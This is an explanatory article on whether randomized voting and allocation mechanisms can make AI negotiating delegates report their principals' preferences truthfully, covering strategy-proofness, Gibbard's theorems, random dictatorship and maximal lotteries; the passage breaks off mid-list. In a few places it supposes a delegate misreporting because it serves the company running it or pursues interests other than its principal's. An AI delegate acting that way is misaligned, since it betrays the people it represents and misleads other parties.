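# Can randomized mechanisms make AI negotiating agents report their principals' preferences truthfully?

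## What it means for a delegate to report truthfully

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a group decision when only the participants know what they want. It has traditionally studied voters, bidders and traders who act for themselves. With AI agents, a person or firm instead describes its wishes to a program that votes, bids or bargains on its behalf.

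Suppose five firms that buy the same component agree to share one supplier because a joint order costs less. Three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have made offers. Each firm is a *principal*, the party whose preferences should count, and sends an AI agent, its *delegate*, to take part in the choice. The fifth firm's purchasing manager likes Cedar best, finds Birch acceptable, and ranks Alder last because of its late deliveries. This preference affects the choice in two steps. The manager instructs the delegate, and the delegate then submits a report to the procedure that picks the supplier.

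Either link can fail while the other holds. The manager might exaggerate the firm's dislike of Alder, hoping to make the delegate negotiate harder, and the delegate might faithfully report the exaggeration. Or the manager might be honest, but the delegate might name Birch instead of Cedar because it has worked out that Cedar cannot win. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) asks separately whether principals are honest with their delegates, and shows that the answer depends on whether the delegate is loyal, meaning that it picks the available action that is best for its principal.

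The first link loses information even when nobody lies. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) distinguish people's inability to state their preferences in full from an agent's misreading of what they do state, and expect better models to reduce mainly the misreading. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured the loss in a simple setting. They had 267 people choose between pairs of gambles and then write instructions for an AI agent. An agent given the written instructions matched 71 percent of that person's later choices, while one given only the earlier choices matched 74 percent. Some of the mismatches probably came from people's own inconsistency, which no delegate could predict. But AI-written instructions did about as well as the choice data, so part of the loss came from how people wrote their instructions.

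### Mechanisms, reports and strategy-proofness

A *mechanism* is a rule, set in advance, that assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages from the participants. The idea goes back to 1960, when the economist Leonid Hurwicz described it as a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a centre, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award. A participant's message is its *report*. For the five firms, a report could be a ranking of the three suppliers.

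Suppose the supplier with the most first-place votes wins, with ties broken alphabetically. Two delegates put Alder first, two put Birch first, and the fifth, reporting truthfully, puts Cedar first. Alder wins the tie, which is the worst result for the fifth delegate's firm. If the delegate had put Birch first, Birch would have won. Under this rule, a delegate sometimes has to misreport to serve its principal well, and to know when and how, it has to guess how the other four will vote.

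A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two suppliers is strategy-proof because a vote for the less preferred supplier can only help it win. The standard example with money is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* uses it to introduce the subject. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to them. For example, a bidder who values the item at $100 and faces a top rival bid of $80 can bid $100 and win the item for $80. Any other winning bid leads to the same price, and a bid below $80 forfeits a gain of $20. If the rival bids $120, the bidder can win only by paying $120 for something worth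 $100 to them.

### What changes when the outcome is a lottery

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A randomized mechanism uses the participants' reports to set a lottery, then draws the outcome from it. Three guarantees of truthfulness appear often in research on randomized mechanisms and on mechanisms for participants who are uncertain about each other. They differ in how much a participant can know before truthful reporting stops being its best option.

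A randomized mechanism is *universally truthful* if it is a lottery over strategy-proof rules, so that no one can gain by misreporting, even if they know the result of the draw. For example, the five firms could draw one firm at random and adopt its first choice. If they draw the fifth firm, its delegate gets Cedar by naming Cedar, and if they draw another firm, the delegate's report has no effect. The delegate therefore no longer has a reason to name Birch instead of Cedar.

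A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if misreporting never raises a participant's average payoff, though it may raise the payoff for some of the mechanism's random draws. Suppose the chosen supplier has one express-delivery slot to sell, worth between $0 and $100 to the only firm that might buy it. The firm's delegate reports a value, and the mechanism draws a number between 0 and 100, all equally likely. If the report is at least that number, the mechanism sells the firm the slot for half the reported value. For a firm that values the slot at $60, a truthful report wins 60 percent of the time and gains $30 with each win, an average of $18. Reporting $80 wins more often but gains only $20 with each win, an average of $16. Reporting $40 also averages $16. A report of *r* earns an average of (*r*/100) × (60 − *r*/2), which is highest at *r* = 60. But a delegate that knew the draw would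 be 10 could report $10 and pay $5, instead of the $30 it would pay after a truthful report.

The mechanism can close that gap by charging the drawn number. The truthful firm still has a 60 percent chance of buying and still pays $30 on average when it does, but truthful reporting is now best for every draw. Nisan says this difference matters because participants may not be indifferent to risk and because the mechanism may not be able to hide its random numbers from them.

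Designers often accept the weaker guarantee, truthfulness in expectation, because it lets them achieve more. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) shows that, for one type of auction, a rule that is truthful in expectation can get as close as desired to the highest possible total value with a manageable amount of computation. No universally truthful rule for the same auction can guarantee appreciably more than half of that value unless the communication it requires grows exponentially.

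The third guarantee concerns uncertainty about the other participants and applies to rules with or without a random draw. A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if truth is a delegate's best report on average, provided that it has correct beliefs about the others and they report honestly. Suppose two firms compete for the delivery slot, and the higher report wins and pays half of what it reported. If the rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100 and its delegate reports it truthfully, the calculation for the $60 firm is the same as in the previous example, with the rival's value replacing the random number, so truth is its best report. But if the firm's delegate learns that the rival never values the slot above $20, it can report slightly more than $20, win every time and pay about $10. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the designer has judged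 what each delegate knows.

### Why expected utility comes in

Averages require a way to value lotteries, which a ranking doesn't provide. For example, the fifth firm ranks Cedar above Birch above Alder, but that doesn't tell us whether it would prefer Birch for certain or a coin toss between Cedar and Alder. Expected-utility theory assigns a number to each outcome and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If Cedar is worth 1, Alder 0 and Birch 0.7, the firm prefers Birch for certain, since the toss is worth 0.5. If Birch is worth 0.3 instead, the firm prefers the toss.

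Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the term "strategy-proof" to rules in which rankings determine the probabilities of outcomes. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no one can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Because the mechanism receives only rankings, truthful reporting must give the highest expected utility for every set of utilities consistent with the true ranking. This test is demanding, but it does not require the firms to agree on a scale of utility.

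When payoffs are sums of money, truthfulness in expectation normally also assumes that participants are risk-neutral. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026) state this condition explicitly in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, a study of fair division whose rules are truthful for agents that maximise expected value. In the half-price sale above, a risk-averse firm whose utility rises with the square root of its gain would do best to report $80 for a slot worth $60, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of getting the slot. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012) proves that any allocation rule that is truthful for risk-neutral participants also has a version that is truthful for risk-averse ones, even when the designer does not know how risk-averse they are. That helps in auctions, where the designer can adjust the payments, but a vote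 on a supplier has no payments to adjust.

People do not reliably maximise expected utility. Under the theory, reducing every chance of winning by the same factor should not change which gamble a person prefers. Yet someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, and then prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. Ellis and Huang tested gambles of this form and found that people who showed such reversals more often were harder for an AI agent to predict, especially from their written instructions. An engineer can build a delegate that maximises expected utility exactly, but a guarantee that holds only on average then applies to the delegate's utility numbers, which may represent the person's preferences poorly.

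### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* means that a designer can insist on truthful reporting without losing any result that a mechanism achieves by giving each participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Even if that mechanism involves bluffing and several rounds, there is another that simply asks participants for their preferences, produces the same result, and makes truth the best report.

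The proof of the revelation principle constructs a mechanism that collects participants' true values and, in the words of Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), "lies for them." Goldner (2022), in *DS 574 Algorithmic Mechanism Design Lecture #3*, gives a contrived example in which an auctioneer triples every bid and then runs a second-price auction on the tripled bids. Every bidder's best strategy is to bid a third of its true value. A machine placed in front of the auction could collect the true values, divide each by three and submit the results. Lying to the machine could only make it submit something other than the bidder's best bid, so nobody gains by lying.

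The same argument works for strategies that are best only on average, given beliefs about the others, as in the two-firm sale of the delivery slot. In an ordinary first-price auction under the same beliefs, each firm would bid half its value, and the sale's rules do that halving for them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, working independently, with extending it to strategies that depend on beliefs. Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

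Much like the machine in the proof of the revelation principle, an AI delegate takes a description of what the principal wants and works out what move to make. Dube calls this the "revelation principle run in production" but points out that the machine in the proof plays each participant's best strategy by construction. A commercial delegate might play a different strategy because it lacks skill or because it serves the company that runs it.

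The principle only converts procedures that already achieve a result into truthful ones, so it does not guarantee that a good truthful rule exists. Theorists use it mostly to prove impossibility. Once they have shown that no truthful direct rule achieves some goal, they know that no procedure involving bluffing or bargaining can achieve it in equilibrium either. For group choices the negative results are severe. The first, *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973), proves that without chance, only trivial procedures give every participant a best strategy whatever its preferences. The principle also does not guarantee that participants will settle on the intended equilibrium when a mechanism has several, and some of the others may be much worse.

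Free-form haggling is also a game, in which offers and arguments are the messages and a deal takes effect when both sides accept. But no one has designed its payoffs to make candour the best policy, and it usually isn't. The Nobel Prize explainer describes Erika, who owns a piano and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer whose valuation she does not know. If she asks only what the piano is worth to her, she gains nothing from the sale. So she asks for more, and sometimes loses a sale that would have benefited them both. A delegate bargaining for Erika faces the same trade-off. In theory, the revelation principle applies to haggling too, so a designer who knew how the delegates would bargain in equilibrium could build a truthful rule with the same results. But no one knows how language models would bargain in equilibrium in open-ended conversation.

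### Incentives and honesty

An incentive-compatible rule gives a delegate nothing to gain by lying, but it doesn't guarantee that the delegate is honest. A delegate can also be honest under a rule that rewards lying. Under the most-first-places rule, an honest delegate would have put Cedar first, and its firm would have got a worse result than if the delegate had lied. Even under a strategy-proof rule, a delegate may misreport because it misunderstood its instructions, learned in training to hedge, or is pursuing something other than its principal's interest.

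The incentive to be truthful can also be very weak, because a rule can ensure that lying never helps a delegate without ensuring that it hurts. When the firms pick one firm at random and adopt its first choice, the second and third places in a ranking never affect the outcome. A delegate loses nothing by filling them in at random, and a planner who later reads the rankings to learn which supplier was the popular fallback could be badly misled. The guarantee also covers only the report itself. It gives a delegate no reason to be truthful about its firm's order volumes or experience with Alder when talking to the other delegates before the vote.

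### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof that a rule is strategy-proof covers every possible report, so it holds even against a delegate far better at strategy than any person. But it holds only under the model's assumptions, which are typically that each participant submits one report, nobody makes side deals, nobody can tamper with the draw, and the delegate wants the best outcome for its principal. To find out which proofs still hold under collusion, fake participants or a rigged draw, theorists have to add those possibilities to the model and redo the analysis. Worst-case calculations put an upper bound on the value a truthful rule can lose, but the loss may be far smaller in ordinary cases.

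None of this shows how delegates actually behave. Laboratory experiments can show that, because the experimenter assigns the preferences and can compare them with the agents' reports. But the results are specific to the models and instructions tested, and a later model may behave differently. Trials in which agents negotiate freely for real people come closest to actual use. Researchers can record the deals the agents make in these trials, but it is much harder to tell whether an agent misrepresented its principal during the negotiation unless the researchers separately found out what the principal wanted.

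## Proofs about voting: what adding chance allows

When a group chooses between two options by majority vote, no participant can gain by misreporting its preference. Problems arise with three or more options. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers every rule that collects a ranking from each participant and picks one winner without using chance. As Gibbard states it, any such rule is manipulable (someone can sometimes gain by misreporting), dictatorial (one participant always gets its first choice among the possible outcomes), or limited to at most two possible outcomes.

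The supplier vote from the previous section, with its alphabetical tie-break, is manipulable because the fifth delegate can switch the result from Alder to Birch by naming Birch. Suppose two delegates rank Alder above Birch above Cedar, two rank Birch above Alder above Cedar, and the fifth ranks Cedar above Birch above Alder. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second would fix this case, since Birch would beat Alder by seven points to six when everyone is truthful. But either of the delegates that rank Alder first could then move Cedar above Birch, which would tie Alder and Birch at six points and let Alder win on the tie-break. By the theorem, under any fix where all three suppliers can still win and no firm has full control, some delegate will in some cases be able to gain by misreporting its ranking.

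### Why no rule without chance escapes

A proof for two delegates and three suppliers contains the main idea. It starts with a strategy-proof rule under which any of the three suppliers can win. Once the first delegate has submitted a ranking, the second delegate's menu is the set of outcomes it can still bring about by varying its own ranking. A truthful ranking must get the second delegate its favourite outcome on the menu, since otherwise it would submit a different ranking that does.

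The menu always includes the first delegate's top choice. Some pair of reports makes Alder win. A first delegate that likes Alder best could submit the first report in that pair, so its truthful ranking must also make Alder win against the same second report. A supplier therefore wins whenever both delegates rank it first. The menu also depends only on the first delegate's top choice. If two rankings with Alder first led to different menus, one with Cedar and one without, a second delegate that ranked Cedar first and Alder second would get Cedar in one case and Alder in the other. The first delegate would then submit the ranking that led to Alder even when the other was its true ranking.

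Suppose that when the first delegate names Alder, the menu contains Alder and Birch but not Cedar. Suppose also that the first delegate ranks the suppliers Alder, Cedar, Birch, and the second ranks them Cedar, Birch, Alder. The second delegate gets Birch, which is the first delegate's last choice. If the first delegate had named Cedar, both would have put Cedar first and Cedar would have won, so the first delegate gains by lying. A strategy-proof rule therefore cannot produce a two-item menu, so the menu after each top choice must contain either only that supplier or all three.

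The rule cannot mix these cases. Suppose naming Alder left only Alder on the menu, while naming Birch left all three suppliers. A first delegate that ranked Birch, then Alder, then Cedar, and faced a second delegate whose first choice was Cedar, would get Cedar by telling the truth and Alder by lying. So either the menu always has one item, which makes the first delegate a dictator, or it always has three, which makes the second delegate the dictator. An induction extends the result to larger groups. The final step needs a third supplier, because with only two, the rule "Alder unless both prefer Birch" is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

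A group that wants a full ranking of fallback suppliers faces a similar obstacle. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that, with five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategy-proof rule can output a whole ranking, treat all voters equally, and place one option above another whenever every voter does.

### What Gibbard proved about lotteries

The random draw from the previous section, which adopts one firm's first choice, is called *random dictatorship*. With the five firms' rankings, it gives Alder a 40 percent chance, Birch 40 percent and Cedar 20 percent. If the fifth delegate names Birch instead of Cedar, the chances become 40, 60 and 0 percent. The lie moves the delegate's 20 percent from its firm's favourite supplier to the second choice and does not change the other 80 percent. If Cedar is worth 1 to the firm, Birch 0.7 and Alder 0, the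 firm's expected utility falls from 0.48 to 0.42. The delegate doesn't need to predict the other votes, and the firm needs to tell it only which supplier is best.

Gibbard gave this as one of three "unattractive" examples of strategy-proof lottery rules. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Among the five firms, Birch beats Alder by three to two, and both beat Cedar by four to one. Birch therefore wins in two of the three possible pairs and Alder in one. A delegate can affect the result only by changing which of the two drawn options wins, and a false report can only change the winner to the one its firm likes less. The third example tosses a coin to choose between the other two rules.

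Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that every strategy-proof lottery rule for rankings is a mixture, with fixed probabilities, of two kinds of rule. A *unilateral* rule depends on only one participant's ranking. A *duple* rule restricts the outcome to two options chosen in advance.

The restriction comes from limits on how probabilities can change when a delegate swaps two neighbouring options in its ranking. Suppose the fifth delegate swapped Birch and Alder, leaving Cedar on top, and this raised Cedar's chance of being chosen. A delegate that cared about Cedar far more than the other two would then make the swap even if it was false. If the swap lowered Cedar's chance, such a delegate whose true ranking was the swapped one would report the original ranking instead. So a swap can change only the probabilities of the two options involved, and the option that moves up must not lose probability.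 Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, restate Gibbard's proof that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for truthful reporting.

### The efficiency condition

Short summaries often omit a condition needed to make random dictatorship the only fair, strategy-proof lottery rule. Without that condition, a lottery that gives every option the same chance, whatever the reports, also qualifies, because it treats everyone equally and gives nobody a reason to lie. So does a majority vote between two options drawn at random.

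The missing condition is *ex post efficiency*, which means that the rule never selects an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. When participants rank at least three options without ties, the only strategy-proof rules that meet this condition are random dictatorships. A random dictatorship gives each participant a fixed chance of being the one whose first choice is selected. If the rule must also treat participants equally, those chances must be equal.

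This follows from the mixture theorem. If a mixture includes a duple rule confined to Alder and Cedar, it sometimes picks one of them even when every firm ranks Birch first. If it includes a unilateral rule that, for some ranking, gives a chance to something other than the top choice, it sometimes picks a lower-ranked option even when every firm submits that ranking. In both cases everyone would have preferred another option, so a mixture that avoids such outcomes can contain only dictatorial rules. The argument uses only cases in which all participants agree on the best option, so it is enough to require that a unanimous favourite always wins.

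Relaxing the condition slightly still leaves a rule that is mostly random dictatorship. Brandt and colleagues prove that if a strategy-proof rule limits the chance of choosing any unanimously inferior option to (1 − *ε*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of options, then random dictatorship must make up at least a share *ε* of the rule. With three suppliers, a rule that caps this chance at 1 in 30 must be at least 90 percent random dictatorship.

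The proofs also show how far a strategy-proof rule can respect majorities. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, as Birch does among the five firms. With *m* options, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee such an option a probability above 2/*m*, which is 20 percent for ten options. Picking two options at random and holding a majority vote between them achieves this limit.

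Ex post efficiency also permits lotteries that every participant would exchange for another. Suppose one firm ranks Alder first, Birch second and Cedar third, and another ranks them in reverse. Each values its first choice at 1, Birch at 0.9 and its last choice at 0. Random dictatorship tosses a coin between Alder and Cedar, which has an expected value of 0.5 to each firm, so both would prefer Birch for certain. Both would gain from a pact to name Birch, but each would do better by breaking it. Gibbard proved that the only strategy-proof rules that never produce such a lottery are ordinary dictatorships, which involve no random draw.

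### Asking how strongly each principal cares

Asking AI delegates to report a utility for every option, instead of a ranking, does not help. They could easily do so, and the utilities would show how strongly both firms like Birch, which a ranking doesn't. But the economist Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that, with at least three options, a lottery rule based on reported utilities can be strategy-proof and always select a unanimous favourite only if it is a random dictatorship, which ignores everything in the report except the top choice. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof.

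A rule designed to find compromises between two firms shows what goes wrong. Each firm reports a utility from 0 to 1 for each of three suppliers. If the firms have the same favourite, that supplier wins. If their favourites differ and both firms value the remaining supplier at 0.5 or more, the remaining supplier wins. Otherwise, a coin flip decides between the two favourites.

Suppose the first firm values Birch at 1, Alder at 0.9 and Cedar at 0, and the second values Cedar at 1, Birch at 0.6 and Alder at 0. With truthful reports, the favourites are Birch and Cedar, and Alder fails as a compromise because the second firm values it at 0. The result is a coin toss between Birch and Cedar, which is worth 0.5 to the first firm. But if the first firm's delegate misreports Alder at 1 and Birch at 0.9, the favourites become Alder and Cedar, and Birch qualifies as the compromise. The first firm then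 gets Birch for certain, which is worth 1 to it.

Dutta and colleagues show that this opening appears in any such rule that sometimes compromises. For two delegates, they first prove that each has a fixed share of the probability, whichever options are in dispute. They then suppose that a third option has a positive chance of winning. A delegate whose true favourite is that third option could pretend to favour something else, as in the example. For neither delegate to gain from this, the probabilities would have to add up to more than one, which is impossible. The paper extends the result to larger groups by treating two delegates as one and repeating the argument.

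The impossibility depends on the freedom to report very small differences in utility. If any two unequal utilities must differ by some minimum amount, Dutta and colleagues can construct a strategy-proof rule that is not a random dictatorship. But as that minimum shrinks towards zero, such rules converge to random dictatorships wherever they have a limit.

Weakening the truthfulness requirement does not remove the incentive to exaggerate either. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) uses a weaker requirement, that truth be best on average. It shows that, without payments, only dictatorship meets this requirement and is also fully efficient as judged before the participants learn their preferences. A mechanism could also return a shortlist instead of a single winner. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under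 Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) proves that truthful lotteries over shortlists again reduce to random dictatorship when participants value a shortlist by its expected utility and the rule respects unanimity. If participants must regard all members of a shortlist as equally likely to be the final choice, somewhat more rules are possible, such as those that draw a pair of participants.

### When delegates may report ties

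The results for rankings assume that no one is indifferent between two options, but real principals often are. If a firm has told its delegate only that it wants Cedar, the delegate has no basis for ranking Alder and Birch.

When the drawn delegate has several joint favourites, random dictatorship needs a way to choose among them. The usual extension is random serial dictatorship, which puts the delegates in random order and has each in turn narrow the remaining options to the ones it likes best. This is still strategy-proof and ex post efficient, but sometimes another lottery would be better for some delegates and worse for none.

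Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, give an example with four participants and four options. Call the fourth supplier Dogwood, and let the firms have these preferences:

| Firm | Best | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alder, Cedar | – | Birch, Dogwood |
| Second | Birch, Dogwood | – | Alder, Cedar |
| Third | Alder, Dogwood | Birch | Cedar |
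| Fourth | Birch, Cedar | Alder | Dogwood |

Random serial dictatorship gives Alder and Birch a probability of 7/24 each, and Cedar and Dogwood 5/24 each. A coin toss between Alder and Birch would be just as good for the first two firms, which would still have an even chance of a supplier they like. It would be better for the third and fourth, which would keep an even chance of a favourite and no longer risk their last choice. This improvement does not depend on the firms' exact utilities.

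Brandl and colleagues proved that, with four or more participants and four or more options, no strategy-proof rule that treats all participants alike and all options alike can avoid such waste. The result is strong because it uses undemanding definitions of efficiency and strategy-proofness. A lottery counts as inefficient only if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone under every set of utilities consistent with the rankings. A misreport counts as successful only if it raises the delegate's expected utility under every such set. A rule that allows no successful misreports in this sense is called *weakly strategy-proof*. Gibbard's stronger version also rules out misreports that raise expected utility under even one such set.

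The researchers found the proof by computer. They treated each option's probability, for each combination of rankings, as an unknown and wrote the requirements as equations and inequalities. Four participants and four options allow 31,640,625 combinations, or 60,865 if those that differ only in labels count once. That was still too many, so the researchers started from the example above and added only combinations that small misreports could reach. Within minutes, a solver showed that no probabilities could satisfy every requirement. The contradiction follows from 94 constraints on 47 combinations, and Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, confirmed the complete argument. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) later gave a proof that uses 13 combinations and takes less than two pages.

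When voters cannot rank options as tied, weak strategy-proofness allows many more rules. Brandt and Lederer show that one such rule gives each option a probability proportional to the square of its number of first-place votes. For the five firms, this gives Alder and Birch 4/9 each and Cedar 1/9, which favours popular options more than random dictatorship does.

But this guarantee is of limited use against a delegate that knows its principal's utilities. If the fifth firm values Birch at 0.7, reporting truthfully under the squared rule is worth about 0.42 to it, while falsely naming Birch is worth about 0.48. The rule still counts as weakly strategy-proof because the same lie would leave a firm that valued Birch at 0.3 worse off. The delegate knows its firm's value for Birch, so it can lie when that helps and report truthfully otherwise.

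### Maximal lotteries

The main alternative to random dictatorship is the *maximal lottery*, which puts majority support ahead of strategy-proofness. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and the first detailed study to Peter Fishburn in 1984. The lottery can be defined by a game in which two players each name a supplier without seeing the other's choice. The player whose supplier would win a head-to-head vote scores the margin of victory, and the other loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is a way of picking a supplier at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

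If there is a Condorcet winner, naming it is always safe, and it gets probability 1. Chance is used only when majority preferences form a cycle. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which majorities prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each option then has a one-third chance.

On the five firms' truthful rankings, the rules give these results:

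| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Strategy-proof | Ex post efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places | 100% | 0% | 0% | No | Yes |
| Equal chance for every supplier | 33% | 33% | 33% | Yes | No |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 33% | 67% | 0% | Yes | No |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 40% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% | No | Yes |

Maximal lotteries also pass the stricter efficiency test that random serial dictatorship failed in the four-supplier example. Brandl and colleagues note that, of the requirements in their impossibility theorem, these lotteries violate only strategy-proofness. Standard linear programming can compute them efficiently, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses them to compare AI models based on people's preferences. The paper also notes that small changes in the mix of voters can shift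 the lottery's odds, even when every head-to-head winner stays the same.

The incentive to lie appears when majority preferences form or nearly form a cycle. Suppose one firm ranks three suppliers Alder, Birch, Cedar, a second ranks them Birch, Cedar, Alder, and a third ranks them Cedar, Alder, Birch. Each supplier then has a one-third chance of being chosen. If the first firm values Alder at 1, Birch at 0.7 and Cedar at 0, this lottery is worth about 0.57 to it. If its delegate instead ranks Birch above Alder, Birch becomes the Condorcet winner, beating each other supplier by a majority, and the firm gets 0.7 for certain.

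A firm that values its second choice less may have the opposite incentive. Suppose the first firm's true ranking is Alder, Cedar, Birch and the other firms' rankings are as before. Cedar is then the Condorcet winner. If the firm values Cedar at 0.3, its delegate can pretend to prefer Birch to Cedar. This creates a circle, which leads to a lottery worth about 0.43 to the firm.

Brandt and colleagues use two sets of rankings to show that no rule that always selects a Condorcet winner can be strategy-proof for all utilities. To find a lie that benefits its principal, a delegate has to know or guess how the others will vote. Maximal lotteries therefore favor the principal whose delegate best predicts the other votes, while under random dictatorship predicting them doesn't help.

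### Restricting preferences or adding payments

The impossibility theorems apply when participants may have any preferences. If a designer knows that certain preferences will not occur, better rules may be available. The classic case is *single-peaked* preferences, where the options lie along a line and each participant has an ideal point, liking options less the further they are from that point in either direction.

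Suppose the five firms must agree on a delivery day, and their ideal days are the 3rd, 5th, 8th, 12th and 20th of the month. The mechanism picks the median, the 8th. The firm that prefers the 12th gains nothing by reporting the 31st, because the median would still be the 8th. Reporting a day before the 8th would move the median further from its ideal. Every firm does best by reporting its true ideal day, and the mechanism needs no lottery.

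The median works because, with an odd number of single-peaked participants, it is a Condorcet winner. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, study all situations in which such a winner is certain to exist. If the number of voters is odd, choosing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof. A delegate who prefers another option is not part of the majority that prefers the winner to that option, so it cannot reverse the result by changing its report. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch also prove that this is essentially the limit, because on any sufficiently connected larger set of possible preferences, random dictatorship is again the only strategy-proof rule under which every option can win.

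A designer who uses the median must therefore be confident about the shape of every principal's preferences. A firm that wants delivery either before or after a holiday shutdown, but not during it, has preferences with two peaks. If the mechanism accepts only an ideal day, the firm's delegate cannot state this preference, and its best report depends on what the other delegates report. For contracts with several terms, taking the median of each term separately works if the firms judge the terms independently. But if a late delivery is acceptable only at a low price, the terms interact, and for standard models of such preferences, strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity and don't use chance are again dictatorial.

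In another restricted setting, a group can get the effect of random dictatorship without drawing anyone at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers how to adjust one AI model to many people's preferences, assuming those preferences are linear in the model's impact. A single model aimed at the weighted average of everyone's ideal impact can then replace a lottery over individual ideals. Linearity also makes other strategy-proof rules possible. But the approach requires options that can be averaged, so it doesn't apply to a choice between Alder and Cedar.

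Designers can also restrict the strength of principals' preferences without restricting their rankings. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) studies a rule that adopts any option ranked first by all but *k* voters and otherwise uses random dictatorship. With five firms and *k* = 1, a supplier that four firms rank first wins outright. In this case, the rule is strategy-proof only if each firm values its second choice at most half as much as its first, on a scale where its last choice is worth 0.

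Suppose three delegates name Birch, one names Alder, and the fifth firm likes Cedar best. If the fifth firm values Birch at 0.7 and Alder at 0, a truthful report gives it 0.62, while naming Birch gives it 0.7. If it values Birch at 0.3, the truthful report is better, at 0.38 against 0.3. A designer cannot directly check which value is the firm's. Even knowing the utilities exactly would not always be enough. Lederer proves that with four or more options, no rule that always selects a Condorcet winner is strategy-proof, even if every ranking comes with a single known pattern of utilities. With three options, such a rule can be strategy-proof, but only if the second choice's utility is exactly halfway between those of the first and the last.

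Payments can make truthful reporting optimal whatever the firms' rankings. The standard method extends the second-price auction. Each delegate reports how much money each option is worth to its firm, the mechanism picks the option with the highest total, and each firm pays the loss its report imposes on the others.

Suppose the other four firms together value Alder at $90,000, Birch at $100,000 and Cedar at $40,000, while the fifth values them at $0, $35,000 and $50,000. Birch wins with a total of $135,000. The fifth firm pays nothing, because Birch would have won without it. If its delegate exaggerated enough to make Cedar win, the firm would owe $60,000, the amount the others lose by getting Cedar instead of Birch. Cedar is worth only $15,000 more than Birch to the fifth firm, so it would end up worse off.

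This method assumes that principals can put a dollar value on every outcome, that they can afford the payments, and that a dollar matters equally to them whatever the outcome. It also gives more influence to those willing to pay more. That may be acceptable for firms choosing a supplier, but not for citizens voting on a law, where a rich person and a poor person may care equally about the result yet report very different sums.

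## Proofs about dividing items and agreeing on a price

The impossibility theorems for voting concern groups in which everyone shares one outcome. When a group divides items, each participant usually cares only about what it receives, so a rule can give several participants their favourites at once. When two parties trade an item for money, payments can also reward truthful reports. Truthful rules exist in both settings, but they lose some of the value the participants could have had.

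### Random serial dictatorship

Suppose the chosen supplier has four weekly delivery slots, on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and four firms, North, South, East and West, need one each. No money changes hands. Under random serial dictatorship, each delegate submits a ranking of the slots, and the mechanism draws one of the 24 possible orders of the delegates with equal probability. The first delegate in that order gets the slot it ranked highest, and each later delegate gets the remaining slot it ranked highest. *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (Manea, 2009) notes that universities often assign student housing this way and that New York City used the rule in one round of placing pupils in schools.

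A delegate's ranking affects neither its place in the order nor what the delegates ahead of it take. When its turn comes, the mechanism gives it the remaining slot it ranked highest, so a truthful ranking gets the best slot that any ranking could get. This is true for every order, so the rule is universally truthful, although people and language models in experiments do not always rank truthfully.

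The rule also treats participants with the same ranking equally and is ex post efficient. With up to three participants, it is the only strategy-proof rule with both properties. Whether this holds for larger groups was a long-standing open problem when *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023) appeared.

### Odds that everyone would exchange

Ex post efficiency rules out waste only after the draw. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) studies waste in the odds each agent faces before the draw. In its best-known example, North and South both rank the slots Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, while East and West rank them Tuesday, Monday, Thursday, Wednesday.

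North's odds depend on its place in the order:

- At the front, it gets Monday.
- In second place, it gets Tuesday if South went first, which happens one time in three, and Monday otherwise.
- In third place, it gets Wednesday, because the two delegates ahead always take Monday and Tuesday between them.
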